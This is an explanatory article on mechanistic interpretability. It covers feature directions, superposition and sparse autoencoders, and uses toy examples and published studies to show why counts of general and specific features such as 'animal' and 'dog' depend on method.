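# Counting general and specific features in neural networks

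## Features, directions and sparse autoencoders

A *feature* is a property of the input that a neural network represents internally, such as that a photograph shows a dog or that a passage is in French. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that examines the inside of a network as well as its outputs, describe what a network has learned largely by listing its features. Some of these lists have millions of entries, and they mix general features with specific ones. One photograph can match "animal", "dog" and "spaniel", and a list may have an entry for each. The length of a list depends on the method used and the settings the researcher chose. How many features the network itself has is a separate question that is harder to answer.

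### Activations as sums of directions

Each layer of a neural network computes a vector of numbers, the *activation*, for each image or token (a word or piece of a word). Each number in the vector is the output of one neuron. Some neurons come close to tracking a single property, such as the neurons in vision networks that respond to curves. Others, which researchers call *polysemantic*, respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

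For this reason much of the field looks at directions instead. A direction in activation space is a fixed pattern across many neurons at once. Under the *linear representation hypothesis*, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions, one for each feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory and practice, write the activation h(x) for an input x as

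h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)·w₁ + ρ₂(x)·w₂ + … + ρ_d(x)·w_d

Here ρⱼ(x) measures how strongly property j is present in the input, and wⱼ is the *feature direction*, the vector along which the network encodes that property. The word "feature" often refers to both the property and the vector. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends distinguishing "content" (what the network represents) from "vehicle" (the internal pattern that represents it).

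Word embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to words, provide well-known evidence that features correspond to directions. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect this format. Most of the computation in a network consists of linear operations, so a neuron in the next layer can pick up a feature in a single step if it is stored along a direction, but not if it is stored non-linearly. The feature itself can still be a very complicated function of the input, since only the last step, from feature values to activation, is a plain sum. The paper also notes that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be, which matters for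 counting them.

### Superposition

A space of m dimensions can contain at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. Storing more features than dimensions in this way is called *superposition*, and the unwanted pickup is called *interference*.

Shi and colleagues represent three features in a plane by unit vectors w₁, w₂ and w₃ at 120 degrees to one another, so the inner product of any two is −½. Each feature is read by taking the inner product of the activation with that feature's direction and replacing any negative result with zero (an operation called ReLU). If only feature 1 is present, with strength 2, the activation is 2w₁ and the inner products are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU changes these to 2, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths. If features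 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, the inner products are ½, ½ and −1, so both features are read at half strength. If all three are present equally, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish that input from one with no features. Three features therefore fit in two dimensions only if they seldom occur together, which requires them to be *sparse*, meaning absent from most inputs.

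For any three directions in a plane, the largest overlap between two of them is at least ½. For d unit directions in m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))), the Welch bound. This bound is very low in high dimensions. For 131,072 directions in 512 dimensions, it is about 0.04.

Elhage and colleagues showed that ordinary training produces such arrangements. They trained very small networks to compress a set of made-up features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. In one case, the network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were always present, it kept the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. The layer held more features because they had become rarer,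 while its size stayed the same.

Correlation between features also changes the number of directions. When two features a and b always occurred together and the network had too few dimensions to represent every feature, it kept only their joint direction, (a + b)/√2, and discarded the difference between them, so two properties of the data became one direction in the network. These results come from toy models, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of them carries over to real networks.

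Theory gives no useful ceiling on the number of features in a layer that researchers could check their lists against. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number can be exponential in the number of neurons, even if the next layer must be able to read every feature linearly. The required dimension depends mainly on how many features are active at once. In the results that Shi and colleagues collect, a single linear readout needs a dimension that grows roughly with the square of that number, but only with the logarithm of the total. Elhage and colleagues derive a tighter limit for their toy setting, in which the total grows only in proportion to the dimension. Each of their features has a fixed chance of being present, so adding features also increases the number active at once.

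### What qualifies as a feature

All of this assumes that the list of features is known. In a toy model it is, because the experimenter made the features up. For a trained network, someone has to define what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and were careful not to commit firmly to any of them.

"Toy Models of Superposition" considers three definitions of a feature. The first is any function of the input. According to the paper, this is too broad, because the properties researchers find seem to be basic abstractions that form reliably across networks. "Cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat+car" and "cat−car" seem to be mixtures of features. The second definition includes only properties that humans can understand. But a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure that nobody has yet described, and it would be strange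 to exclude that structure for this reason. The paper was written with a third definition in mind, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they appear across vision networks above some minimal size. This definition is slightly circular, according to the paper, and a footnote adds that it is unhelpful in the much more common case of features that researchers have only hypothesised about or seen in superposition.

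If a feature is any function of the input, "animal" and "dog" are both features, as are unlimited others. Both also qualify if a feature must be easy to understand. If a feature is something a large enough network would give its own neuron, both probably qualify, along with a great many others. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently general vision model might benefit from representing every species of plant and animal, and a language model every person ever mentioned in writing. They often imagine an infinite series of features whose importance shrinks towards zero. The number of features would then have no natural limit and would depend on how large a network one is willing to imagine.

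The remark about "cat+car" is of limited help, because "animal" also groups cats with other things. If "animal" is a feature and "cat+car" is a mixture, the difference has to come from the data, in which animals have a lot in common, or from the network's use of the whole class. Researchers can test for either.

Later definitions differ. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines a feature as a unit that cannot be decomposed into simpler independent factors. Under this definition, "dog" may not count as a feature if the network builds it out of "animal" and something else. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace of the representation space, and deciding whether a given subspace means anything takes further evidence. Every space contains infinitely many subspaces, so counting features under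 this definition requires an additional criterion.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a much firmer answer. It turns the linear representation hypothesis into a postulate that there is a dictionary of M feature directions and every activation is an exact sum of at most K of them, so K is the length of the longest description. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this dictionary is in a strong sense the only efficient one. No other well-behaved dictionary that rebuilds every activation exactly has shorter descriptions, and any smaller one needs descriptions at least twice as long. If this held for real networks, the number of features would be a fact like the number of chemical elements. Peng and colleagues describe M as unknown and likely very large.

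One condition of the uniqueness result is that the features occur in every combination. Nested features such as "dog" and "animal" fail this condition because every dog is an animal, so the result does not apply to them. Peng and colleagues treat nested features in a separate theorem about what a dictionary trained on data recovers.

### The sparse autoencoder

Nobody knows a trained network's feature directions beforehand. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations, can look for a property the researcher has already named, but it cannot produce a list of features. The standard tool for producing one is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on a large stock of activations from the first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to decades of work on sparse coding.

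An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation h into a list z of non-negative numbers, one for each *latent*. The decoder turns that list back into an approximate activation ĥ:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Each row of U, together with the matching entry of b, determines when one latent fires and how strongly. Each column of D is a direction of length one, which the latent adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its value, and c is a constant offset. Training adjusts U, b, D and c to make the following loss small, on average, over many activations:

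loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the researcher sets its weight λ.

A made-up case with two-number activations and three latents shows the parts at work. Let the decoder directions be (1, 0) for "in French", (0.6, 0.8) for "mentions a dog" and (−0.6, 0.8) for "legal text", with no offset. Let the encoder rows be (1, −0.75), (0, 1.25) and (−0.6, 0.8), each with a bias of −0.1. For the activation (3, 1.2) the encoder computes 3 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 2.0 for the first latent, 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4 for the second and −1.8 + 0.96 − 0.1 = −0.94 for the third, which the ReLU sets to zero. The decoder then returns

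2.0 × (1, 0) + 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.84, 1.12)

which is close to the original. The squared error is 0.16² + 0.08² = 0.032. With λ = 0.32 the penalty is 0.32 × 3.4 = 1.088, and the loss comes to 1.12. Latent values of 2.1 and 1.5 would have rebuilt the activation perfectly, at a loss of 1.152. The imperfect answer is cheaper because the penalty also falls when active latents shrink, a known defect of this design that several later ones set out to remove.

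The number of latents is the *width* of the dictionary, which is three in this case. The average number active on one input is *L0*; two were active on this input. The researcher sets the width directly but controls L0 indirectly through λ, because a heavier penalty leaves fewer latents active. In a later design, the TopK autoencoder, the researcher sets the number of active latents directly, and the SAE keeps only that many of the largest values.

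A latent is part of the SAE and may not match a feature of the network. Early papers blurred this distinction. When Bricken and colleagues refer to the 4,096 features of their main run, they are counting latents. Shi and colleagues avoid calling latents "features" because the method is meant to establish that match. In this they follow *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The caution seems justified. Joshi and colleagues point out that a trained SAE is evidence that one sparse set of directions rebuilds the activations well, but not that the set is unique. Shi and colleagues also report that SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

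### Four numbers and the counting question

Several different numbers can be mistaken for "the number of features". One is the dimension of the activation space, which comes from the network's design and was 512 in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied. Another is the width of the SAE's dictionary, meaning its number of latents, which researchers choose. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on that same model.

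Another count is the number of latents that ever fire, which can fall well short of the width because some latents go dead in training and never respond to anything. For the largest SAE in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which was trained on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, Shi and colleagues report a width of 34 million and roughly 12 million live latents. The gap depends heavily on the training recipe. In another project they describe, up to 90% of latents died at large widths without countermeasures, but with countermeasures only 7% died in a dictionary of 16 million.

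The fourth number is how many features the network has, which can't be calculated from the other three. According to Shi and colleagues, the Gemma Scope release warns that many of its latents probably overlap, and that 30 million latents would not show that there are 30 million features.

Counting only live latents and removing exact duplicates would not close the gap, because one activation can have several good descriptions. If we add a fourth latent that points straight at the earlier activation (3, 1.2), for "French text that mentions a dog", the lowest loss the SAE can reach on this input drops from 1.12 to about 1.01, with one active latent instead of two. The network hasn't changed, but the list has a new entry that looks as legitimate as the old ones. In real SAEs, too, a larger dictionary often has several narrow latents where a smaller one had a single broad latent.

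Bricken and colleagues asked whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features, or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. They stayed agnostic, though finding similar features in different models suggested to them that features have some existence beyond any one model. Counting general and specific features raises a narrower form of this question. Suppose a list of one network's features includes "animal", "dog" and "spaniel", and all three apply to the same photograph. Does the network represent three things, or one thing that the list describes at three levels of detail? What evidence about the network's directions or behaviour could distinguish these two possibilities?

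## How a general feature and its specific cases share directions

"Animal" is a *parent* feature and "dog" is its *child*, because "dog" is present only when "animal" is. A child can also be a parent, as "dog" is to "spaniel". *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as the set of inputs it applies to, so the child's set lies inside the parent's. Under that definition, "animal" and "dog" are different concepts if at least one input contains an animal but no dog. The network does not necessarily have a separate direction for each, however.

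The directions for "animal" and "dog" overlap because a dog activation also contains whatever the network uses to mark animals. If a researcher averages the activations for many dog inputs and subtracts the average for unrelated inputs, the result combines what is particular to dogs with what dogs share with other animals. The same procedure for cats picks up the same shared part. Superposition is not the cause, since a general feature and its specific case would overlap even in a layer with more dimensions than features.

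### One network and several counts

Suppose a network has three perpendicular directions of length one, p, a and b. It represents an animal of no stated species as p, a dog as p + a and a cat as p + b, and its activation is zero when there is no animal. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In this network

cos(dog, cat) = (p + a)·(p + b) / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

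cos(animal, dog) = p·(p + a) / (1 × √2) ≈ 0.71

If the vector for "spaniel" is p + a + s, where s is perpendicular to both p and a, it has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with "dog" and 0.58 with "animal".

The overlap causes interference. The inner product with the dog direction, scaled to length one, is 1.41 for a dog and 0.71 for a cat, so a cat registers half as strongly as a dog. The cat's false reading comes entirely from p. The inner product with a alone is 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat.

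The number of features in this network depends on how the researcher counts them. Suppose first that the data contain only dogs and cats, in equal numbers, and that the researcher subtracts the mean activation before looking for directions, as is common. The mean is p + (a + b)/2. Subtracting it leaves (a − b)/2 for every dog and −(a − b)/2 for every cat, so a single direction, a − b, accounts for all the variation. "Animal" disappears because it is the same in every example. A researcher who keeps the mean and gives each species its own direction counts two features, and one who lists the parent and the two offsets counts three. Listing all of these vectors, the two species directions as well as the parent and offsets, gives five.

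| Description | Directions | Count | Entries that apply to a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast left after subtracting the mean | a − b | 1 | 1 |
| One direction per species | p + a, p + b | 2 | 1 |
| Parent plus offsets | p, a, b | 3 | 2 |
| All of the named vectors | p, a, b, p + a, p + b | 5 | 3 |

The five vectors span only three dimensions, since two of them are sums of the others. Each still has a reasonable meaning. The vector p stands for "animal", a for what sets dogs apart from animals in general, and p + a for "dog". The list is misleading if someone reads it as five things the network can vary independently.

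The choice of data also changes the count, even when the network stays the same. If the researcher adds inputs with no animal in them and again subtracts the mean, the variation fills two dimensions instead of one. Adding inputs with animals of unstated species as well raises the number of dimensions to three.

### When the children determine the parent

With only dogs and cats, the children are exclusive (no input has both) and exhaustive (every animal is one or the other). The parent's value is then just the sum of its children's values:

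ρ(animal) = ρ(dog) + ρ(cat)

The value on the left adds no information once the two on the right are known. The data also don't determine the parent's direction. Let p′ = p + (a + b)/2 and c = (a − b)/2. Then a dog is p′ + c and a cat is p′ − c, which reproduces every activation as exactly as the original description does. The new parent p′ is perpendicular to its offset c, just as p is to a and b, so perpendicularity can't show whether p or p′ is the network's "animal". *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) builds a similar arrangement into its model of image categories, in which children cluster around their parent and their offsets are perpendicular to it.

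The sum rule fails for the sentence "The vet said the animal would recover", where the parent is present and both children are absent. The activation is p. No weighted sum of p + a and p + b equals p, so a list with only those two directions can't describe this input. The parent can also vary in strength independently of its children. For example, an article about wildlife that mentions one dog might have the activation 2p + a, which also needs a third direction.

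Even then, some dependence remains, because the data never contain a without p, which the uniqueness result of Peng and colleagues would require. The inputs p, p + a and p + b fit a list of one parent and two offsets (p, a, b) as well as they fit a list of three whole animals (p, p + a, p + b). Both lists have three entries, but the entries are different.

Zhang and colleagues work out when SAE latents can pick out such sets exactly. A latent with a ReLU fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. In the example, one boundary separates animals from everything else and another separates dogs from other animals, so two latents are enough. If dogs sit in the middle of the other animals, no single latent can isolate them. Several latents that must all fire together still can, unless some of the other animals lie inside the region the dogs enclose. Zhang and colleagues single out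 hierarchical concepts as a hard case because the child has to be separated from the rest of its parent.

### Perpendicular offsets in real language models

The example assumed that p is perpendicular to a and b. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derive this property from a requirement on a model's output and then look for it in Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B. They work at the last layer, where the model takes the inner product of its final activation with an *unembedding vector* for each token in its vocabulary. A token with a larger inner product gets a higher probability of coming next.

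They require that adding the "animal" vector to the final activation should make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of different kinds of animal. A vector that also favoured mammals over birds would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". Every animal word, such as "cat" or "dog", must therefore have the same inner product with the animal vector.

Perpendicularity follows in one more step. Subtracting the animal vector from the mammal vector gives a vector for the contrast between mammals and other animals. That contrast lies wholly within the animals, so adding the animal vector must leave it alone, which requires

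v(animal) · (v(mammal) − v(animal)) = 0

In the example, p·a = 0. The same reasoning applies further down the hierarchy, so the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to the step from "mammal" to "dog". All of this depends on such vectors existing, and Park and colleagues expect training to produce them only approximately.

Whether two vectors are perpendicular also depends on the inner product. Park and colleagues subtract the average unembedding vector and then *whiten* the rest, which means rescaling the space so that the vocabulary's vectors vary equally in all directions. They call the result the causal inner product. With a compensating change to the final activation, rescaling changes the angles between vectors but not the model's predictions. The model's behaviour therefore gives no reason to prefer one scale. In the toy network, doubling the scale along p raises the cosine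 of "dog" and "cat" from 0.5 to 0.8. Any rule that merges directions above some cosine could therefore return a different count after a rescaling that doesn't affect the output.

The choice of inner product matters a great deal in Gemma, where parents and offsets were not close to perpendicular with centring alone and the ordinary inner product. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) also reports that an autoencoder trained on unwhitened unembedding vectors found no coherent features. These results suggest that whitening is useful, but they are weak evidence that the network itself uses the whitened angles. Park and colleagues note that their whitening technique applies only to the final layer and leave the geometry of internal layers open.

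For the test, they used WordNet, a hand-built database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. They kept 593 noun and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, and counted all the words below a category in the hierarchy as members of it. They then estimated a vector for each category with a form of linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction that separates the category's words from the rest while keeping the projections of those words close together.

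Park and colleagues found a usable vector for most categories. When they fitted the vector on 70% of a category's words, the remaining words had projections onto it close to 1, in units of the vector's length, and random words had projections close to 0. Across the noun hierarchy, the cosine between a parent's vector and the offset from it to a child's vector was also close to 0. The results for verbs and for LLaMA-3 were similar.

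They also calculated that adding the vector from "plant" to "animal" raises the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 on average. The average change for reptile words against mammal words was −0.06, close to the zero the theory predicts, but the standard deviation was 1.22, so the odds between particular words did shift. At the last layer, this calculation involves only inner products between vectors. It therefore restates the geometry in terms of output and gives little evidence about whether earlier layers use a general animal feature.

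### Random concepts and shuffled words

The first version of the paper lacked strong controls. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reran the published code on lists of emotion words and on five lists of unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". The plots looked much the same as those for animals. Park and colleagues had reported that sibling categories form the corners of a simplex (a triangle, for three categories), and the nonsense lists formed one too. This part of the criticism is strong because any three points that are not on a line form a triangle. One commenter tried tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary and again got simplices, though smaller than the one for animals.

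The post also objected that "joy" and "sadness" were perpendicular when they ought to be opposites. Park replied that the plot was made without estimating a vector for "joy". When he estimated one from the same word lists, its cosine with "sadness" was 0.22, and the cosine between "sadness" and the difference of the two was 0.68, which is far from perpendicular. Siblings with a common parent, here "emotion", would have a small positive cosine. He agreed that the original experiments needed more baselines, and a revised version of the paper added them.

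One baseline replaces each category's parent with a randomly chosen category. The cosines are then far from zero, so Park and colleagues conclude that high dimension alone does not explain their result. That is correct, but the baseline is easy to beat because random pairs could not have produced cosines near zero. If r and d are unrelated vectors of equal length, they will be nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space, and subtracting r from d will give a vector whose cosine with r is about −0.71.

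As a harder control, Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors among the words at random, so that "mammal" and "animal" became arbitrary sets of vectors, one still nested inside the other. Parents and offsets stayed perpendicular. An appendix to the paper explains why, using the average of a category's word vectors as a stand-in for its estimated vector. For example, with six mutually perpendicular word vectors, each of squared length L, the parent could be the average of all six and the child the average of three of them. The parent's squared length is then 6L/36 = L/6, and the inner product of child and parent is 3L/(3 × 6), which is also L/6. The offset is the child minus the parent, so its inner product with the parent is L/6 − L/6 = 0. Nested word lists therefore produce the predicted angle whatever the words mean, and the perpendicularity in the full WordNet lists is not evidence that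 the model encodes a hierarchy.

To remove the nesting, Park and colleagues drew 70% of each category's words independently, so that the child's sample was no longer contained in the parent's. The cosines stayed near zero with the real vectors but fell to around −0.2 with the shuffled ones. The same averaging argument gives a similar value, about −0.24, for perpendicular word vectors and a child half as large as its parent. Averages of unrelated vectors depend heavily on which words are sampled, whereas animal words have enough in common that two different samples give nearly the same average.

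This last control does show something about meaning, though it supports the shared component more directly than the exact right angle. The cosines between siblings also support a shared component. "Bird" and "mammal" had similar vectors in Gemma, and the similarity between siblings vanished after shuffling. In the toy network, the corresponding cosine is the 0.5 between "dog" and "cat", which would be 0 without p.

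A commenter on the post suspected that whitening makes most of the results trivial, because it pushes vectors towards being perpendicular. Whitening can't be the whole explanation, since the shuffled vectors are whitened too and failed the split-sample test. A longer version of the criticism, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argues that the orthogonality and simplex results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. This criticism is fair for the simplices and the full-list test, but too strong for the split samples and the sibling cosines.

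### Where the shared component comes from

A shared component could mean that the network has a feature for "animal", or that the words "dog" and "cat" appear in similar sentences and so receive similar vectors. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) argues for the second explanation. It predicts the geometry from how often words appear near one another, first for word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors, and then for large language models. The leading principal components, which are the directions along which the vectors vary most, should separate broad classes, and later components should separate finer classes within them.

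The toy network behaves this way if we add two plants, oak = q + e and fern = q + f, with all the new directions perpendicular to the old ones. If we subtract the mean from the four species, the first principal component separates animals from plants and accounts for three fifths of the variance. The other two components, a − b and e − f, separate the species within each class. A researcher would count three directions for four species and two classes, and none of the three is p. The paper concludes that hierarchical geometry is real and robust but "need not arise from exact orthogonal concept directions". If so, finding this geometry is not enough to justify counting "animal" as a further feature.

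*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' method handles only concepts expressed by a single token, which leaves out cases such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player. It studies hierarchies of such entities across intermediate layers. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) explores what perpendicular offsets would be useful for by placing an artificial hierarchy of 84 concepts in two simulated 512-dimensional spaces and gradually tilting the children's offsets towards their parents. As the offsets tilt, the differences between pairs of samples become less parallel across the two spaces. Perpendicular offsets therefore make the two simulated spaces easier to compare, but the simulation can't show that trained networks have such offsets.

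Park and colleagues argue that when an SAE lists "animal", "mammal" and "bird" separately, the vectors overlap strongly and are hard to disentangle. They recommend instead listing the parent and the offsets, which are cleanly separated and, in their view, equally interpretable. This method gives a count of three in the toy network.

A standard SAE is unlikely to return this list even if the network is organised that way. For a dog, one latent along p + a at strength 1.41 incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than separate latents for p and a at strength 1 each. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves more generally that in an optimal dictionary, no latent turns on only while another is active. An offset such as a would break this rule because it is never present without p. Exclusive categories such as "mammal" and "fish" are stable entries whatever the angles between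 them, provided that at least half of the inputs contain no animal. Dorrell therefore warns against concluding that a network has no hierarchy just because its SAE lists only the specific cases. The sparsity penalty would favour such a list even if the network stored "animal" along its own direction.

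## Feature splitting in larger dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues (2023) compared SAEs of different widths trained on their one-layer language model and noticed that a wider dictionary can replace one broad latent with several narrower ones. They called this *feature splitting*.

Their best-known example involves base64, a way of writing binary data, such as an email attachment, as a string of letters and digits. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The dictionary with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The digit latent also made a digit less likely as the next token, probably because the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token.

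The third latent followed no obvious rule. It responded strongly to a token that stands for a row of spaces, which led Bricken and colleagues to decode the strings. When decoded, the examples that activated it most contained stretches of ordinary text in ASCII, a standard character code. The top examples for the other two latents contained none, a distinction nobody had set out to look for.

Splitting can be described using sets, as Zhang and colleagues do for concepts. Let A be the inputs on which the broad latent fires, and B₁, …, Bₖ the inputs on which each of the k narrower latents fires. In a clean split, every B lies inside A, and together they cover A. This is a weak requirement, because any division of A meets it. There are 2⁹⁹ − 1 ways to divide 100 inputs into two non-empty groups, and very few of them match a property that anyone could name. Nested sets therefore don't show that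 the network itself divides the inputs the same way.

### Detecting a split

Bricken and colleagues looked for related latents in dictionaries of different widths by comparing when they fired. Ordinary cosine similarity can miss a split. Suppose a broad latent fires with strength 1 on 100 tokens and a narrow latent fires with strength 1 on four of them. Their cosine similarity is 4/(10 × 2) = 0.2 over the 100 tokens, which suggests a weak connection, but it is 1 over the four tokens where the narrow latent fires. Bricken and colleagues used masked cosine similarity, which takes the larger of the two numbers. They linked two latents if it exceeded about 0.4, a cut-off they chose to keep the graph small enough to draw.

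The graph was more complicated than a tree because latents at one width could split, and parts of different latents could merge, at the next. Wider dictionaries still generally had more specific latents. For example, a latent for "the" in mathematical writing had a counterpart in a wider dictionary for "the" in writing about machine learning.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, look for splits within a single dictionary. Their method needs a property named in advance, and they used the first letter of a token. They first train a probe on all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero, and keep the k latents with the largest weights. They then train a second probe on those k latents alone, which is called a k-sparse probe, and compute its F1 score. F1 combines precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right)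 with recall (the share of true cases it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If one latent fires on 90% of the tokens that begin with L and on nothing else, F1 is about 0.95. Adding a latent that covers the other 10% raises F1 to 1. Chanin and colleagues count a split when an additional latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. They chose this threshold after looking at cases where the rise was between 0.05 and 0.1.

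One such case was the letter L in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents. One latent fired on tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". F1 jumped when the probe could use both, whereas for the letter N it stayed roughly level as k increased. Across the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues tested, splits were more common when fewer latents were active per input. They don't regard this kind of split as a serious problem, since a researcher can easily find both latents, and whether one latent or two is more useful may depend on the purpose.

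The threshold affects the count, however. If 50 latents each covered a separate fiftieth of a letter's tokens without errors, the gain from each new latent would shrink as k rose, falling below 0.03 after the eighth. The test would therefore count eight latents instead of 50. The test also can't determine whether "starts with L" is one feature of the network or two, because it takes the property as given and measures how many latents the SAE needs to cover it.

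### Width and frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues found splitting in a much larger model. They trained SAEs of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven. The two larger SAEs also covered subjects missing from the smallest. Both had a group of latents for earthquakes near the ones for San Francisco, where the smallest had nothing similar.

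Templeton and colleagues tested how complete the dictionaries were. They gave Claude a prompt containing a concept, took the five latents that fired most strongly on the prompt's last token, and had the model describe what each one responded to. A human rater then judged whether any description specifically identified the concept. Claude could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but even in the largest dictionary, they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

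Concepts that appeared more often in text were more likely to have their own latent. Templeton and colleagues measured this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of live latents. When they rescaled frequency by N, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a latent nearly coincided for the three dictionaries. With 12 million live latents, the 50% point is slightly less than one mention per 12 million tokens. For a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens, they would expect to need about a billion live latents.

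A similar rule may apply to splitting. At the three widths, 2%, 35% and 65% of latents were dead, which leaves about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live ones. San Francisco had 1, 2 and 11 latents, so its count grew almost in proportion to N. We would expect this if a narrow topic within San Francisco needs about the same frequency to get a latent as a rare chemical element does. But this is a single example, and the frequency measurements covered only concepts that a single word can name.

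The rule has other limits. Templeton and colleagues counted mentions by searching for the name as a word, which gives false matches for an element such as lead. They trained the SAEs on text much like Claude's own training data, so they couldn't separate the effects of a concept's frequency in the two datasets. Several latents can also together represent a concept that has no latent of its own. In their example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

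"Scaling Monosemanticity" says its dictionaries were quite likely orders of magnitude short of all the features in Claude. It gives no estimate of the total and no way to know when every feature has been found, and it questions whether "all the features" is the right way to think about the problem. With its methods, finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training Claude did.

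### Finer features or combinations

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features which an SAE of unlimited width would return. On this view, many of these features are similar, and the network packs them close together in activation space. A small dictionary can't list them all, so it has one latent for a whole cluster. The finest latents would then be the best guide to what the network represents, and the exact width would matter less because each width would describe the same features in more or less detail.

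They also proposed that the directions in a cluster are similar because they have similar effects on the output. A full stop is usually followed by a space and a capital letter, so features for full stops in different contexts should all make tokens that begin this way more likely, and their directions will tend to lie close together.

The conjecture also made sense of some odd latents. The smallest dictionary had latents that fired on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. The network could get the same effect by learning which tokens usually follow a given token, so it had no evident reason to use its middle layer to represent single tokens. In wider dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many "P" latents for different contexts, with different effects on the output. They concluded that the single "P" latent was a blurred version of these more specific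 ones.

The competing explanation is that the sparsity penalty causes the dictionary to learn the narrow latents as combinations of more general features. Suppose a network has 10 features for common words such as "the" and 20 for subjects such as topology. There are 200 ways to pair a word with a subject, and a wide enough dictionary could have a latent for each pair. Counting these latents as the network's real features would give 200 features instead of 30.

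Much of the evidence for finer features fits this explanation equally well. Latents for "the" in topology and "the" in algebra would have similar directions because both contain the direction for "the", just as "dog" and "cat" overlapped because both contained "animal". Their different effects on the output also fit both explanations. Bricken and colleagues found that the latent for "the" in machine learning favoured words such as "dataset" and "classifier", while the broader mathematical latent favoured general terms such as "denominator" and "remainder". But in a one-layer model, the direct effect of two added directions on the next-token scores is close to the sum of their separate effects, so a combination of "the" and "machine learning" would favour "dataset" too.

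The penalty can favor using a latent for a common combination of features, even when that leaves none for a rare feature. Suppose three features have perpendicular directions, and each is either absent or present at strength 1. Two of them, "the" and "mathematics", are common and often occur together. The third, "chess notation", is rare and occurs alone. An SAE with three latents could have one for each feature, or it could have one for "the" outside mathematics, one for mathematics without "the" and one for the pair, leaving none for chess notation. With a penalty weight λ of 0.2 and the best possible latent values, the losses are as follows.

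| Input | One latent per feature | Pair latent, none for chess |
|---|---|---|
| "The" alone, or mathematics alone | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| "The" in mathematics | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Chess notation | 0.19 | 1.00 |

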